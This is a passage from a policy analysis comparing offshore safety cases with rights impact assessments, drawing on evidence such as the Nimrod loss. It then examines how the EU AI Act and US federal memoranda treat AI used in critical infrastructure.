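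A later official review also relied on opinion. In June 2020, HSE recommended keeping the current offshore regulations after surveys, workshops and interviews with operators, safety representatives and inspectors. According to the UK Government's published review, most respondents thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. They know the system well, but few have worked under a modern alternative.

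### Why accident figures don't settle the question

Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the rules took effect in 1993, but this could be due to chance. If the old rules would have allowed one every 25 years on average, Britain would have had about a 27% chance of avoiding one for the next 33 years without any improvement in safety. Smaller fatal accidents are more common, but there are usually so few in a year that a single day with several deaths can hide a trend.

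Gas and oil releases are more useful to count, since any of them could start a fire and there were 4,294 between 1992 and 2012. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp modelled the number of releases per installation from 1995 to 2011. Allowing for age, type, location and water depth, releases per installation fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They say the decline reflects the commitment of operators and the regulator to the principles behind safety cases.

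That conclusion is stronger than the results justify. Every platform had to have an accepted safety case by the end of November 1995, so the study has almost no earlier period for comparison. Adding the oil price to the model shrinks the yearly fall to 0.8%, which is no longer statistically significant. Adding production as well turns the fall into a rise of about 2%, which is also not significant. In a second model, designed for counts that vary more widely, the fall stays between about 3% and 5% a year but also loses its significance.

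The timing also casts doubt on whether safety cases caused the drop. The study's estimates for each year from 1996 to 2004 are all within about 8% of the 1995 level. The drop came later, with releases about 40% below the 1995 level by 2008 to 2010. (The same model's estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to believe when the raw counts were falling.) If safety cases caused the drop, they took about ten years to do it. The decline in oil and gas production since 1999 could explain part of it.

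HSE was not satisfied at the time either. Twenty years after Piper Alpha, HSE's chair, Judith Hackitt, spoke of "the failure to reduce the number of hydrocarbon releases", as edie reported. Major and significant releases then fell to 61 in 2008/09, the lowest since HSE took over, before rising to 85 and falling back to 73, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*. A comparison of only two of those years could show either an improvement or a decline in safety, depending on the years chosen.

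Even with good figures from the 1980s, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the safety case. After Piper Alpha, operators had to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines, and HSE replaced the energy department as regulator. Some companies also started work early because they knew from Cullen's recommendations what to expect. The rules might therefore have led to improvements before 1993, and later improvements might be unrelated to them.

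HSE accepted different platforms' safety cases at different times, so researchers could try to check whether releases fell at each platform soon after acceptance. But the release figures start in 1992, which leaves a very short period before acceptance to compare against. The comparison also could not separate the effect of writing a safety case from the effect of having inspectors read it.

### What NASA's contractors found

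NASA paid for a broader review of assurance cases, the general name for structured arguments that a system is safe, secure or otherwise fit for use. After a first report on twelve examples, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) examined seven claims that supporters make, using published case studies and interviews with experts.

*When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarises a review that supported most of the claims about assurance cases. The reviewers easily found support for the claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, and considerable support for the claim that they help with complex or novel technology. The reviewers were less sure that assurance cases are an efficient route to certification, which may be true only once an organisation has experience with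 them. They also found that the rigour of the format can make a case harder to read.

None of the seven claims is that assurance cases reduce accidents. The closest is that they are "successful where suitable", which is hard to disprove because a supporter can always call a failed case unsuitable. Many of the experts were also describing methods they used for a living.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", even though they work at the University of York, the home of Goal Structuring Notation, and so had reason to be more favourable. They point out that few safety activities have better evidence, partly because no company wants to pay for the same engineering project twice to see which method works better. They think the useful question, which nobody has answered, is whether safety cases do more good than other ways of spending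 the same money, such as following detailed technical standards.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed.

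The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team produced the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case did not identify the danger from the hot pipe and the refuelling system. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry's report, Haddon-Cave (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

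Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts that BAE Systems left many hazards in the Nimrod safety case marked "Open" or "Unclassified" and did not disclose this when it handed over its work. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case look like a formality.

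Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's management. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned that too few people, with declining experience, were trying to keep old aircraft flying. Officials dismissed its findings as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry then gave its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20%, reorganised it repeatedly and abolished the post of RAF chief engineer. The officers responsible for the safety case also had to deliver the savings, and they gave the safety case too little attention.

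Both sides of the argument about safety cases cite this accident. Critics argue that four years of work produced false assurance that made the aircraft more dangerous. Defenders can point to Haddon-Cave's conclusion, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. Both may be right. But a careful safety case needs competent authors, an adviser who reads the reports and managers with time to act. People like that might have found the hot pipe without a safety case.

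The government accepted nearly all of the review's 84 recommendations, Haddon-Cave said in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. The ministry later reviewed and rejected the recommendation to call the documents "risk cases", which was meant to make writers look for danger rather than assume safety, according to Feakins and colleagues. A new name would probably have changed little. Haddon-Cave's practical advice to write short cases in-house, in language that equipment operators can understand, was more useful. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed routine outsourcing and a lack of input from operators among the faults of military safety cases.

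### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the safety case itself. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which is a form of confirmation bias. In an email discussion, Leveson (2014) contrasted safety cases with rules that prescribe a specific process. An engineer who must follow a fixed process does not choose which evidence the regulator sees.

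Suppose engineers test a dosing controller on 40 simulated floods, and it sets a dangerous dose in three. They examine those three simulations, find an unrealistic assumption in each, and leave them out of the safety case. Each decision may be reasonable and made in good faith. But if nobody examined the other 37 simulations as closely, some of those may be equally unrealistic, and the controller's perfect record would be a result of selective checking.

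Many safety engineers accept at least part of the criticism. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Peter Ladkin (2014), a specialist in computer safety, replied to Leveson by asking why, if the bias is so serious, the engineers who certify parts of civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades". They also judge evidence that a manufacturer has assembled, and flying is very safe. Leveson could answer that civil aviation's detailed standards leave a manufacturer less room to choose its evidence.

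A fixed process can miss hazards, as the inspections of Piper Alpha showed, because its writers decide in advance what engineers will look for. For a learned controller, the writers would have to include failures that nobody has seen yet.

An independent challenger can help counter confirmation bias by looking for what the writers missed. HSE's 588 notes suggest that this can work, and QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows how it can fail. QinetiQ was formally independent because it was a separate company, but the ministry needed an adviser who would read the reports and object. HSE's inspectors could also withhold acceptance, which gave operators a strong reason to answer them.

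*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) replies to Leveson that a good safety case also includes reasons the system might be unsafe. Under the claim "the controller sets safe doses in floods", the people writing the case would list everything that could make the claim false, such as a sensor that clogs with silt, and then answer each point or admit that they can't. A reviewer can see an unanswered doubt much more easily than a missing one. But the people arguing that the system is safe also choose which doubts to list, and a writer who is sure that it is "safe anyway" may list only the easy ones.

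A third reply is that authors should state how confident they are. Numbers would be convenient but are hard to combine. If a safety claim depends on five others and the engineers are 95% confident in each, their combined confidence is about 77% if the doubts are independent. If all five doubts come from the same sensor, it could be close to 95%. The engineers often won't know which applies. Rushby (2017) notes that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence and found that they could produce implausible results. A plain sentence about what the team is least sure of may be more useful to a regulator than a single percentage.

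### What happens to completed rights assessments

Rights assessments have no equivalent of the gas-release figures, because nobody keeps a national count of discriminatory decisions or privacy intrusions that could be compared before and after assessments become compulsory. Researchers have mostly studied simpler questions, such as whether organisations complete and publish the documents. Nearly all of this work concerns decisions about individuals or the handling of personal data rather than control functions.

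Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before automating certain decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards are required, and departments must publish the results. In 2024, a register compiled at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, but departments had published only around 20 assessments. Some of the other systems may not have needed one, because the rule covers only some decisions and exempts older systems, but an outsider can't tell which ones did.

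*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York City by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found a similar problem. A city law requires employers to publish bias audits of some of the software they use to choose staff. The researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers have a good deal of discretion over whether the law applies to their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. A utility that decides for itself whether its controller needs a rights assessment would have the same discretion.

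Public bodies in the Netherlands have tried FRAIA, a rights assessment that a team completes through structured discussion. In 2024, researchers at Utrecht University, where the method was developed, published lessons from 15 of these exercises. Assessments with expert support are a good way to improve the method, but they can't show what happens when a busy organisation has to fill in a compulsory form alone.

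The most informative comparison dates from the 2000s, when two US departments planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to assess the effects on privacy. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) that the State Department's assessment was cursory and the Department of Homeland Security's was much more thorough. Homeland Security had a privacy office with its own experts and some standing in the department. Two departments are a tiny sample, but their shared legal duty cannot explain the difference.

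### Have they ever stopped anything?

A rights assessment has helped stop at least one project. A regional authority in southern France wanted to use facial recognition at the entrances of two secondary schools, in Nice and Marseille, and sent its data protection impact assessment to the national regulator, CNIL. In October 2019 CNIL concluded that the plan was disproportionate, because the schools could control entry in less intrusive ways, such as badges. A court annulled the region's decision a few months later. The region had not dropped the plan after its own assessment, and it took an outside reader, CNIL, to apply the proportionality test.

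In Britain, South Wales Police completed an assessment before using live facial recognition on crowds. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the assessment inadequate, partly because the force had written it as if the system did not infringe the right to privacy. By then the force had been using the technology for about three years. The people who assessed the Nimrod made a similar mistake when they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" instead of examining whether it was.

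Critics say that cases like this are typical, and that rights assessments are box-ticking by an organisation that has already decided what to do. The organisation that writes the assessment also wants the system, and it seldom faces consequences for a poor assessment. Supporters suggest publication, consultation and outside review as remedies.

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes if the organisation publishes enough. Meta commissioned a law firm to assess its effects on human rights in India, but in 2022 it released only a short summary of the assessment. Human rights groups asked for the full version because they could not judge the findings from the summary.

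Consultation can bring in information that the organisation doesn't have, but people may refuse to take part in something their opponent is paying for. Some did refuse when the mining company Goldcorp hired consultants to assess its Marlin mine in Guatemala. The consultants' 2010 report still advised Goldcorp to stop buying land and expanding the mine until the government had properly consulted local people. Paid assessors can evidently reach conclusions their client won't welcome, although nothing forced Goldcorp to follow the advice.

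Outside review has the best evidence of the three. CNIL and the Court of Appeal both found faults that the people who wrote the assessments had missed or ignored. These are only two cases, and both became well known because the reviewers objected. Regulators may have approved hundreds of other assessments after a quick look, and some assessments may have led organisations to drop bad ideas before anyone heard about them.

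### Five points of comparison

The table compares Britain's offshore safety cases with rights assessments of AI and data systems.

| | Offshore safety case | Rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The operator, often with consultants for the risk calculations | The organisation that wants the system, or consultants it pays |
| Who checks it? | The regulator's specialists, with independent verifiers for critical equipment | Often nobody before use, though organisations must consult the data protection authority if a high risk to personal data remains |
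| Who can refuse? | The regulator, by withholding acceptance | The data protection authority in some cases, but no authority has to approve a FRIA |
| What is published? | Usually not the full case, though workers' safety representatives receive a summary | Canadian departments must publish results, while companies usually choose |
| What happens after a failure? | An investigation, and sometimes a prosecution or public inquiry | A complaint or lawsuit, if the people affected find out |

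The power to refuse is a more likely explanation than authorship for why some safety cases and rights assessments work better than others, since an interested party writes both. Operators changed their platforms when HSE could withhold acceptance, and the French schools did not get their cameras after CNIL objected. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, operated the Nimrod and was also responsible for judging whether it was fit to fly. After Haddon-Cave's review, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying more independently. An independent regulator also needs enough qualified staff to use its power to refuse.

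Rights assessments are published more often than safety cases, at least where the law requires publication. Grid operators could reasonably object to publishing a full safety case, because a list of ways to make a controller fail would help an attacker. They could still publish the main claims, the limits on what the controller can do and the name of whoever checked the evidence.

In the long run, the most important difference between the two instruments may be how easily their errors can be found after a failure. When an aircraft burns or a platform explodes, investigators can compare the safety case with what happened and find where it was wrong. If a grid controller keeps cutting off the same housing estate, there is no wreckage to examine, and each outage may look like bad luck. The people who wrote the rights assessment will never learn that it was wrong unless someone adds up the outage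 hours by district.

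## What does EU law require, and why is infrastructure exempt from the rights assessment?

The EU's AI Act would not require a grid operator to write a rights assessment even if its AI kept cutting off power to the same housing estate. The Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement. Point 2, critical infrastructure, covers AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 27, in the text published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, exempts this area from the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

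The exemption depends on what the software is used for, regardless of who uses it. A city-owned water company will have to carry out a FRIA before it uses AI to screen job applicants, because it is a public body and recruitment is on the list. The same company won't need one to use AI to control the water pressure in its pipes.

### Where the exemption came from

The Commission's original proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment. In June 2022 Brando Benifei, who was steering the bill through a European Parliament committee, called this a crucial omission, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. A legal opinion by AWO (2023), a data rights agency, traces the duty to Article 29a of Parliament's version. Parliament exempted critical infrastructure in that same article.

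Infrastructure is also exempt from the right to an explanation. Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, would have let anyone significantly affected by a decision based on high-risk AI ask for one, with no exception for infrastructure. Article 86 of the final Act grants that right but excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Suppliers also register infrastructure systems with national authorities, while most other high-risk systems go into an EU database.

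Neither Article 27 nor the recital that introduces the FRIA gives a reason for the exemption, though negotiators may have given one in the closed meetings that settled the final text. The most likely explanation is that legislators saw infrastructure mainly as a safety problem. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act lists infrastructure because failures could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt society and the economy. Legislators focused on preventing such failures may have seen a need for engineering checks but little need for a human rights assessment.

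Security could be another reason, since a public list of grid controllers would help an attacker. But that explains the separate register better than the FRIA exemption, because the law could have required the assessment and kept it confidential.

Legislators kept the exemption in July 2026, when they rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 27. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but it cannot amend Article 27 on its own, so ending the exemption would take new legislation.

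### The duties that remain

Although infrastructure is exempt from the rights assessment, Article 9 of the Act still requires the provider, usually the supplier, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to manage them throughout the system's life. The provider must also check its data for bias that could lead to discrimination.

The provider may never have seen the place where the system will work. Suppose a company sells the same load-shedding software to thirty grid operators. It can test whether the software tends to cut off poorer districts, and warn its customers if it does. But it can't know that the cheapest district to cut off in one city is also where most of its home dialysis patients live. Article 9 covers only the risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so the operator is left to discover the dialysis risk,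 but isn't required to look for it.

Article 26 requires operators to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs would help address the complaint that utilities cannot reconstruct what their software did. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

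If the controller uses smart-meter readings or camera images, data protection law may require a DPIA as well.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definition, which includes deaths, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discriminatory power cuts could therefore count as serious incidents, but somebody has to notice the pattern first, and each two-hour cut alone is neither serious nor irreversible.

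The July amendment makes it easier for operators to check for bias. Under the new Article 4a, deployers may process sensitive data, such as customers' health records, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they are not required to do so. Equality bodies can also obtain documents that exist under the Act through the national supervisory authority. For a grid controller, they could read the provider's risk file but not a FRIA, because none would exist.

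### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires providers to reduce each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and to deal with the rest through other safeguards, instructions and training. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify who makes that judgment. It defines risk much as a safety engineer would, but sets no upper limit like HSE's, which is a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death for a member of the public.

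In practice, the provider of an infrastructure system assesses its own product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems. The infrastructure provider can therefore sell its system without the kind of prior acceptance that an offshore operator needs, though national authorities can challenge the assessment later.

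The AI Act's wording also differs from the ALARP test, which could matter a good deal. Suppose a provider could add a second model to its dosing controller to recognise water unlike anything in the training data. The model would cost €3 million and save an expected 0.01 lives, a benefit worth €25,000 at €2.5 million a life. The cost is 120 times the benefit, and the highest disproportion factor in HSE's rules of thumb is ten, so the provider could leave the model out under an ALARP analysis. Read literally, the Act would require the model, because adding it is technically feasible and the wording includes no reference to cost.

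A provider would reply that Article 9 covers only risks it can *reasonably* reduce, and that a reasonable company considers cost. If the courts agree, the Act might be weaker than ALARP, whose gross disproportion test requires a company to spend more on safety than the benefit is worth. Nothing in Article 9 explicitly requires this. Technical standards may eventually settle how providers should decide, but they are late.

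The comparison with ALARP only partly holds for rights. A provider might find that its software gives 2% of customers longer outages because of their disabilities, and judge this "acceptable" because the number is small. A court applying equality law would ask whether the operator could justify treating those customers worse, and the small number affected would not be a justification.

### What changed in July 2026

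The July regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on 27 July 2026. It amends the definition of a safety component, which determines whether an infrastructure system is high-risk. The original definition covered components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. Legislators thought this definition was unclear and risked covering too many systems, so they added that a component performs a safety function only if its *intended purpose* is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

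Under a new Article 6(1a), AI does not count as a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control. Software that schedules pumps for the hours when electricity is cheapest looks like an example.

Article 6(1b) brings back some of the systems that 6(1a) excludes. Whatever 6(1a) provides, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If the pump scheduler's failure could empty a reservoir that firefighters rely on, the scheduler is a safety component even if its provider calls it a cost-saving tool. The rule mentions people's health and safety but not property, so it is less clear whether it covers a scheduler whose failure would only burst pipes and flood cellars.

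The counter-rule is probably the most important part of the amendment for learned controllers. Most controllers do ordinary jobs, such as choosing a dose or a voltage, and their makers sell them as ways to save chemicals, energy or labour, but the way they fail makes them dangerous.

The high-risk duties will also start later than planned. For Annex III systems, including those used in infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as trains, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed delays in writing the standards and setting up national authorities.

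Systems already in service on those dates are mostly exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully installed even one unit by then, it can keep selling identical units without the new duties, so a company that installs its first dosing controller in November 2027 could sell the same product for years. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a controller could behave differently in 2032 and still count as the 2027 design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

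### Why trains take a different route

Annex III covers road traffic but not railways. Trains come under Article 6(1), which deals with regulated products. AI is high-risk under this article if it is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment. The European Commission gives the example of onboard train AI that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. A learned obstacle detector that applies the brakes would surely qualify too.

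But the Act divides Annex I into two sections, and the law on the technical compatibility of Europe's railways is in Section B. For products in that section, the only parts of the Act that apply directly are the classification rule, a new article on testing, and some closing provisions that mainly amend other laws. Those amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes railway rules. Until it does, the Act classes the obstacle detector as high-risk without directly requiring its supplier to manage risks or keep logs.

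This arrangement leaves approval with the authorities that already know the industry. The July regulation describes the same approach for aviation, where the Commission must respect the sector's technical features and not interfere with existing approval procedures. A train builder that had to satisfy both the railway authorities and a separate AI regulator might well get conflicting instructions.

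The weakness is that only machinery law has a deadline for adding AI rules. The July regulation moved machinery into Section B as well, but required equivalent AI rules in machinery law to apply by 2 August 2028. The other laws in that section will incorporate such requirements "in due course". Until then, the obstacle detector has to pass the railways' own procedure for approving changes, which still has no suitable code of practice for it.

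The new Article 60a could help produce some of the missing evidence. It lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in these products under a plan agreed with the authorities, and requires a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The FRIA would not apply to AI in trains even without the infrastructure exemption, because Article 27 covers only systems in Annex III. Metros may not be covered by either set of rules, since the railway law excludes them and Annex III doesn't mention them.

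### Which operators count as critical?

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026. It accepted comments until 23 June, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft also predates the July amendment, so parts of it need checking against Article 6(1b).

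Under the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation its government has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. Suppose a government identifies a city's water company as critical but not the waterworks of a nearby town of 8,000 people. If both buy the same dosing controller, it is high-risk in the city but not in the town, as McCann FitzGerald points out. A failure in the city would poison more people, and the town may have no one to handle the paperwork, but a failure in the town would make its residents just as ill.

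A supplier might not know which of its customers are on the list, because operators don't have to tell their suppliers. The European Commission suggests that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a critical entity can require compliance in its contract without saying why.

The Commission's reading is narrower than the Act's wording, which uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure. That definition covers the assets and networks needed to provide an essential service, and drinking water is an essential service in a small town too. A court could therefore reject the Commission's reading.

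### What is in and what is out

Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft includes examples of what qualifies and what does not.

| System | High-risk? | The draft's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It limits physical harm on the road |
| Senses pressure in a water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
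| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | It contributes to safe operation |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |
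| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Existing safety systems work independently |

Traffic lights and demand forecasts are easy to tell apart, but it is hard to predict from the rule how systems between them will be classified. A translation tool is covered, although it protects a transport network's physical integrity only in the loosest sense. The Commission excludes an imbalance forecasting system, even though it accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems. The sewage forecast is covered, although it too harms people only through what somebody does or fails to do afterwards.

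When infrastructure can function without an AI system, the draft uses that fact in opposite ways. It classifies AI that detects overweight loads on weak bridges as high-risk, and the Commission notes that the bridge can be managed without it, much as a machine can run without its emergency button. But it classifies road-maintenance software as not high-risk, partly because the road system can function without it.

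### The anomaly detectors on both sides

The draft's examples for electricity include three systems that look for abnormal patterns in a grid. Only one is high-risk, and it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability and shutdowns. Of the other two, one warns the control room of an approaching incident so that operators can switch loads in time. The other analyses grid data so that operators can check anomalies and, for example, improve how they run the grid in future.

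It is easy to see why a system for learning lessons from last month's data might be treated differently from one that helps staff in an emergency. The other two examples are much harder to separate. Suppose a detector warns the control room at 14:05 that a transformer is overheating, and an operator moves load to another line at 14:07. The detector matches the high-risk example because it supported a decision about load distribution, but it also matches the exempt one because it gave a precautionary warning that let an operator switch loads.

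Two of the Commission's arguments for exempting the warning system are weak. The first is that the system only gives the operator more options and does not act by itself. But under the same draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III, and the high-risk detector also only supports decisions. The second is that a false warning would not cause an outage. That may be true, but a missed warning is usually more dangerous, especially once operators take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. The Commission does count false negatives as a kind of failure in its chapter on products.

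A better argument is that the warning system is one safeguard among several. The draft tells readers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which resembles the idea of independent protection. A missed warning matters less if a relay will disconnect the overheating transformer anyway. But the classification would then depend on the control room rather than the software, so the same product could be high-risk in one city and exempt in the next.

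The backup rule could also take a dosing controller out of the high-risk class. If a mechanical stop limits the pump, the operator can argue that a wrong command endangers nobody. This rewards good engineering, but someone should check that the stop works and is independent. A provider that relies on the Act's separate exemption for minor tasks has to document its reasoning and register the system, but a provider that decides its product is not a safety component has no equally clear duty to tell anyone.

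The draft's test for infrastructure is also narrower than its test for products. For products, the European Commission says that AI meant only to make a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. The infrastructure chapter instead requires a protective function and excludes systems that merely optimise. Under that approach, a controller that optimises disinfectant doses might be exempt even if its failure could make people across a city ill. Article 6(1b) supports the opposite conclusion and is binding law, so a cautious provider should follow it.

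Providers first decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities, and much depends on how they describe the product. The European Commission has tried to limit their ability to avoid the high-risk category through vague descriptions. If a company markets a general-purpose system for almost anything and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. An operator that connects an advisory model to a valve may also legally become its provider, if the new purpose makes the model high-risk. The operator would then take over the provider's duties, including the risk assessment.

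### Proportionate law or a gap in protection?

Seen as a product-safety law, the Act treats infrastructure sensibly. A pressure sensor makes no decisions about individuals, and asking its owner to list effects on freedom of expression would waste time. Providers must already consider rights. Data protection and equality law also apply, and energy regulators often have their own rules on whom a company may disconnect. There is little evidence that rights assessments improve anything, so an extra form could take engineers away from checking the sensor.

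But this defence is much weaker when a system causes harm while working as intended. The draft's high-risk examples include a traffic-control system that can give some road users priority over others. The Commission lists it because a malfunction could cause crashes or delay ambulances. If the system works perfectly but pedestrians in one district wait longer every day, Article 27 doesn't require any deployer to assess that effect. Another example is cameras and drones that guard electricity sites. The exemption covers them too because they count as infrastructure protection, even though they also watch people.

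Unless another area of Annex III covers its heat-pump controller, the hypothetical electricity company can turn down the heating in 20,000 homes without assessing the tenants' rights under the AI Act. If the purpose is to use the available power efficiently, the company can argue that the controller isn't a safety component, so it is not high-risk as infrastructure and needs no FRIA. If the purpose is to protect the grid from collapse, the controller is high-risk but exempt from the FRIA. Software designed only to prevent violations of the tenants' rights would not count as a safety component, because the draft excludes components that guard solely against non-physical harm.

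A FRIA might not have protected the tenants very well. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) question whether the FRIA model is adequate and argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. Yet even a modest assessment would have made the company list the people in those homes. The exemption makes sense for a pressure sensor or a fire alarm, but it is much harder to defend for a system that decides who gets electricity or who waits at a crossing. Legislators could have exempted only the first kind of system instead of the whole sector.

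Public authorities do not have to wait for the law to change, because Article 27 says who must carry out a FRIA but does not stop anyone else from doing one. A city can assess its own traffic lights, publish the result, and require suppliers to cooperate as a condition of the contract. It also has a legal reason to do so, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds public authorities regardless of what the AI Act exempts. If residents sue, a city that has examined the danger in advance will be in a better position than one that can only argue that Article 27 didn't apply.

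A national law requiring every private grid operator to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) could face a legal challenge, because the AI Act is meant to create a single market with common rules and generally prevents governments from adding restrictions on AI that it does not authorise. The Act does allow laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. A government could therefore require an assessment of how an AI controller affects dispatchers with less legal risk than one of how it affects customers whose power is cut.

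## How do other governments combine safety and rights requirements?

The EU exempts infrastructure from its rights assessment. In 2024, a US federal agency that wanted AI to run a water plant had to assess both whom the system could affect and how it could fail. A new administration rewrote those rules a year later. South Korea, Britain and the UN body for vehicle rules have each divided safety and rights assessment differently.

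### Two categories in 2024

The US rules are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies operate. They bind federal agencies, some of which run dams and power lines, but not private or city-owned utilities. They exclude national security systems and create no rights for the public.

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), also known as M-24-10, defined two categories of risky AI. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB presumed that AI was safety-impacting if it controlled safety-critical functions in dams, power grids, water systems, traffic control or nuclear reactors. Rights-impacting AI was a principal basis for decisions about a specific person or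 organisation that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.

In both categories, the agency had to complete an impact assessment, test the AI in conditions as close as possible to real use, and have it evaluated by an office that had not helped develop it. The impact assessment had to consider how the AI and the wider system might fail, including through users' mistakes, as in a safety case, and document who would be most affected, as in a rights assessment. A footnote gives the example of AI that controls a water treatment process, where the stakeholders may include local residents, state, local and tribal governments, and environmental experts. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency could not use the AI.

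The agency had to name the residents but did not have to consult them. It had to consult affected communities, and test whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, only if the AI was rights-impacting.

A system could fall into both categories. If a federal power agency let AI choose which homes to cut off, both sets of duties would probably have applied, because each choice concerns a specific household. If the AI cut off whole districts, it would probably have been only safety-impacting, and nobody would have had to test whether the same housing estate lost power every time. The EU's rules have a similar gap, though the American one was narrower because every impact assessment had to pay special attention to risks to underserved communities.

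### What the merger changed

In April 2025, OMB replaced these rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21, which combines the two categories into "high-impact AI". OMB still presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact.

| Duty | 2024: safety-impacting | 2024: rights-impacting | 2025: high-impact |
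|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes, including failure modes and the people most affected | Same | Yes, including effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Testing before use | In a real-world context | Same | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent evaluation | By an office that did not develop the AI | Same | By a reviewer in the agency who did not develop the AI |
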